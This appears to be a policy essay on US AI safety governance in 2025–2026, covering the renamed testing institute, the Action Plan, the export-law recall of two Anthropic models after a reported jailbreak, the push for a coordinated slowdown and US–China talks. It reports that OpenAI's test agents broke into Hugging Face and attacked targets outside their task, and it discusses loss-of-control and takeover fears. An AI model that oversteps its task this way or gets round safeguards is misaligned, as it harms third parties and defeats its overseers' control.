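| Testing American models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behavior, automated AI development | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | Not part of the testing task | Look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
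| Foreign rules | Not part of the testing task | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The two dangers missing from the CAISI list are the ones closest to loss of human control. The phrase "such as" leaves room for them, but "demonstrable" is a difficult standard to meet for a risk that researchers expect mainly from future models. CAISI's work on foreign models could help a little, because a method for finding hidden malicious behavior in a Chinese model should also be useful on an American one, if someone decides to apply it.

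Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. Both have a point, because the testing continued but the center now also had to help American companies compete.

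Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February, days after the summit. "Security" usually refers to protection against deliberate attack, theft or misuse, while "safety" also covers accidents and models that act against their developers' wishes. The British institute said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Both governments moved toward weapons and cyberattacks and away from social harms. But the US also asked its testers to fight foreign regulation, which Britain did not, and this could make other countries less willing to trust American test results.

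### Three answers from the safety community

One answer was to describe the risks in terms the administration already accepted. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, treated advanced AI much as strategists treat nuclear material. It argued that governments should track chips and keep model weights away from terrorists. It also warned that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centers. Under the paper's theory of deterrence, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the expectation of sabotage gives each state a reason to hold back.

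This made loss of control a problem for defense officials, since a rival's runaway AI threatens everyone. Lutnick later named some of the same dangers as the paper, although nothing shows that it influenced him. Critics doubted that the deterrence would work, because a state has to know how far a rival has come before it can decide to sabotage it, and AI progress is much harder to see than a missile silo. If the state misjudges a rival's progress, it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

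Others defended government testing. When the White House asked the public for advice on its action plan, Anthropic urged it in March 2025 to keep AISI and build on the institute's voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic presented testing as a matter of national security and also asked for tighter chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations had already argued in January that a stronger AISI would help the United States lead. These defenders got much of what they asked for, since the institute stayed within NIST and continued testing. But voluntary agreements do not replace a reporting duty, because companies can leave them when they become inconvenient.

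In its comment, OpenAI also supported voluntary cooperation with the government, but asked in return for relief from state AI laws through federal pre-emption. Vance's question about who benefits applies better to this proposal than to the reporting duty. The Future of Life Institute instead asked for compulsory off-switches and a moratorium on AI that could escape human control. It too borrowed the administration's language, presenting these measures as a way to protect the presidency from losing control to machines.

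The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, rejected the race altogether. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four paths: light regulation, an American national project, a standoff based on sabotage, and an international halt. They thought the first three were unacceptably risky. An American project might win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built, and a standoff could easily break down.

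They therefore proposed that governments first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and then agree to a halt. Governments could build the switch before agreeing whether to use it. Building it includes tracking advanced chips, a measure Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted for their own reasons.

MIRI held to its main claim that nobody can safely win the race, but it had little to offer officials whose stated policy was dominance. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei made the usual objection that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but MIRI proposed a halt that would bind China too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether China would sign and whether inspectors could catch a country that cheated.

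## Safety as national security testing: the Action Plan and what followed

The Trump administration did not restore the reporting requirement it had ended, but in July 2025 it assigned government testers a long list of work on dangerous AI, citing national security. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later it used export law to force Anthropic's two strongest models off the market. In September the heads of the leading American AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump rejected the idea because of China.

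### What the Action Plan contained

Six months after Trump ordered a plan for AI dominance, the White House published "Winning the Race", the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) ("the Action Plan"). Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House counted more than 90 policy actions in it, most meant to help companies build or sell AI. Agencies were to speed up permits for data centers, offer federal land for them, and arrange export packages of American chips, models and software for allies.

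According to the Action Plan, slow adoption, rather than a lack of good models, kept AI from reaching its potential. The plan lists distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes of slow adoption. That is close to Sullivan's argument for the Biden memorandum, although the same pillar of the plan praises Trump for revoking Biden's order.

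The Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models, "in partnership with" their developers, for two national security risks: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Companies could decline, as they could under the Memorandum. But the plan gave a new reason for testing: because American models lead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. If China is six months behind, testing the best American model shows roughly what a Chinese one will be able to do in six months, and power companies and hospitals have that long to fix their software.

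So even an official who cares only about the race has a reason to test American models. That reason applies to testing a model's abilities, but much less to testing its behavior. Two equally skilled models can differ in how reliably they follow instructions.

The plan came closer to the fear of losing control in its research agenda. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would start a program with CAISI on three problems:

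- interpretability, or working out why a model produces a given output;
- control, or keeping an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly;
- robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail.

The stated purpose of the research was military, since commanders can't rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. The research would also help a developer worried about its own model.

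The biosecurity section was stricter. Anyone using AI to design a dangerous virus would still need to get the genetic material made, often by a company that sells custom DNA. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It called for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises, but set no comparable safety duty for AI developers.

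The plan also asked agencies to explore ways to verify where advanced chips are. Such verification would help counter smuggling and support the kind of chip tracking that MIRI wanted for an international halt.

Other parts of the Action Plan reduced what the government counted as a risk. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organizations use. This mattered more to people who work on social harms than to those who work on catastrophic ones.

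### Support, objections and the fight over state laws

Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for CAISI and for research on interpretability and control, having asked for much the same in March. But it still wanted legal requirements for developers to report on their safety testing, and it criticized the renewed sale of H20 chips to China. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI praised the plan's provisions for testing, preparing for AI emergencies and enforcing chip controls more tightly, but cautioned that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

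Dozens of labor, consumer and civil-rights groups objected to the whole approach, arguing in a rival "People's AI Action Plan" that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules for AI. People worried about catastrophic risk were concerned more specifically that testing remained voluntary.

The plan also put pressure on states over their AI laws. Agencies giving out AI-related funding would consider each state's AI laws and limit the funding if those laws might make it less effective. Bullock doubted this would do much, because he could find no significant source of such funding. The plan also told the Federal Communications Commission to look for conflicts with state AI laws, but he thought the commission probably lacked the power to override many of those laws.

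An attempt at federal pre-emption had already failed in Congress on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried again by executive order, setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatening to withhold some of their broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on the courts. Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed both attempts alongside child-safety campaigners, unions and many Republican state officials. That alliance was broad enough to win votes in both parties, but many of its members cared more about children or states' rights than about catastrophic risk. Trump's order proposed to spare child-safety laws from any future federal pre-emption, which would give some members less reason to stay in the alliance.

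### A voluntary review and a compulsory recall

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers for up to 30 days of access to new models before release. Officials could examine a model but not block its release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews by 3 August and had planned a meeting with industry for the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. The White House had still not published it in September, so outside researchers could not judge whether the tests were any good.

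The government soon showed that it could stop a model by other means. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

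The directive reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the report described access to Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried about China gaining access. Anthropic, however, said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

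It is hard to say who was right without the government's evidence. Fable 5 had already gone through the kind of voluntary testing the administration favored. The American government, Britain's institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test its safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a very broad range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic had also warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new.

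Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to write it into law, with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Garekar noted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that the White House had to use export law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

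The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), though AI researchers usually use that word to mean making a model do what its developers intend.

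Export law is a poor tool for safety because its restrictions depend on the user's nationality. In theory, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. Export law also does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it, if the staff are American.

The recall may also have hurt the United States in the race for market share. The Action Plan was meant to get allies to depend on American AI, but in June those allies learned that the US government could cut off their access in an evening. A foreign company that lost its model that way has good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, since nobody can cut off access to a model the company has already downloaded.

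### The companies ask to slow down

Calls for a slowdown grew over the summer. In June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together, according to Quartz (2026). Then agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, Fortune (2026) reported. In July a public letter asked Washington to help make a verified slowdown possible.

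*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a statement supporting a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026).

On 12 September Dario Amodei joined them. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take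 over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
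3. Democratic governments try to reach a deal with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all said they supported a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei attached a condition. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes it as saying that democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This is his earlier argument that a lead allows time for safety.

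Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but the public American lead was three to eight months by the 2026 measurements. Even if American companies used all of it, they would fall at least four months short of a year. To gain the remaining time, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei asked for both, and urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

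### Trump's answer

Trump replied the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted some regulation without saying what, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also thought winning would help deal with the risks. It might help with an attack from China, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and an American victory would not have made them easier to control.

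Garekar quoted more specific objections from David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy. Sacks saw "regulatory capture" in the proposal, sharing the suspicion of large companies that Vance had voiced in Paris. He wrote that a company frightened by its unreleased models could slow down without "anyone else's permission". He added that companies already had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

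Sacks was right that companies can take some steps without permission, as Anthropic's promise on evaluators shows. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious competitors, and if competitors agree to hold back products together, they may break antitrust law. Lawsuits also come only after the damage. Trump's argument also conflicted with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thought the rules would keep those companies on top.

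Suspicion about motives also came from outside the administration. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. He agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but doubted that the companies should regulate themselves. This is an argument for public rules, whereas Sacks wanted companies to act on their own.

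Bauschard accepted that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued. But he objected that Amodei never explained what a country leading in AI would be ahead in, or how a better model would produce military dominance without the factories, energy and minerals that drones require. He also found it odd to warn that AI might escape human control and then assume that whichever government was ahead would control it. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, he warned that Beijing might act against a very large American lead before it became permanent.

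The dispute also made safety groups' work harder. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned that week with a widely shared warning about the end of the world. According to Romoser and colleagues, Sacks and others said he had coordinated with non-profits that Republicans regard as hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own.

AI companies reached a voluntary accord in early October. It doesn't need Trump's support, but it falls short of the common, enforceable rules that supporters of a slowdown had asked for.

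In a second essay, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a "speed limit" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed each principle in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and complained that Amodei asserted, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

### Talks with Beijing

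China's first response to Amodei was hostile. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to cut off its access to chips and widen the American lead.

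He was right that chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down but also make a joint slowdown look to China like an agreement to stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would never accept permanent second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. For that to work, China would have to believe the pressure would ease once it agreed. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thought a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

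Trump was already due to host Xi Jinping at the White House that month, and the two governments had planned talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged negotiators to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. Axios reported that after the summit the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers by accident, because that country's government could quickly say it had not ordered the attack.

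Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed in writing to a narrower version, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

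None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would be close to the international halt MIRI proposed in 2025.
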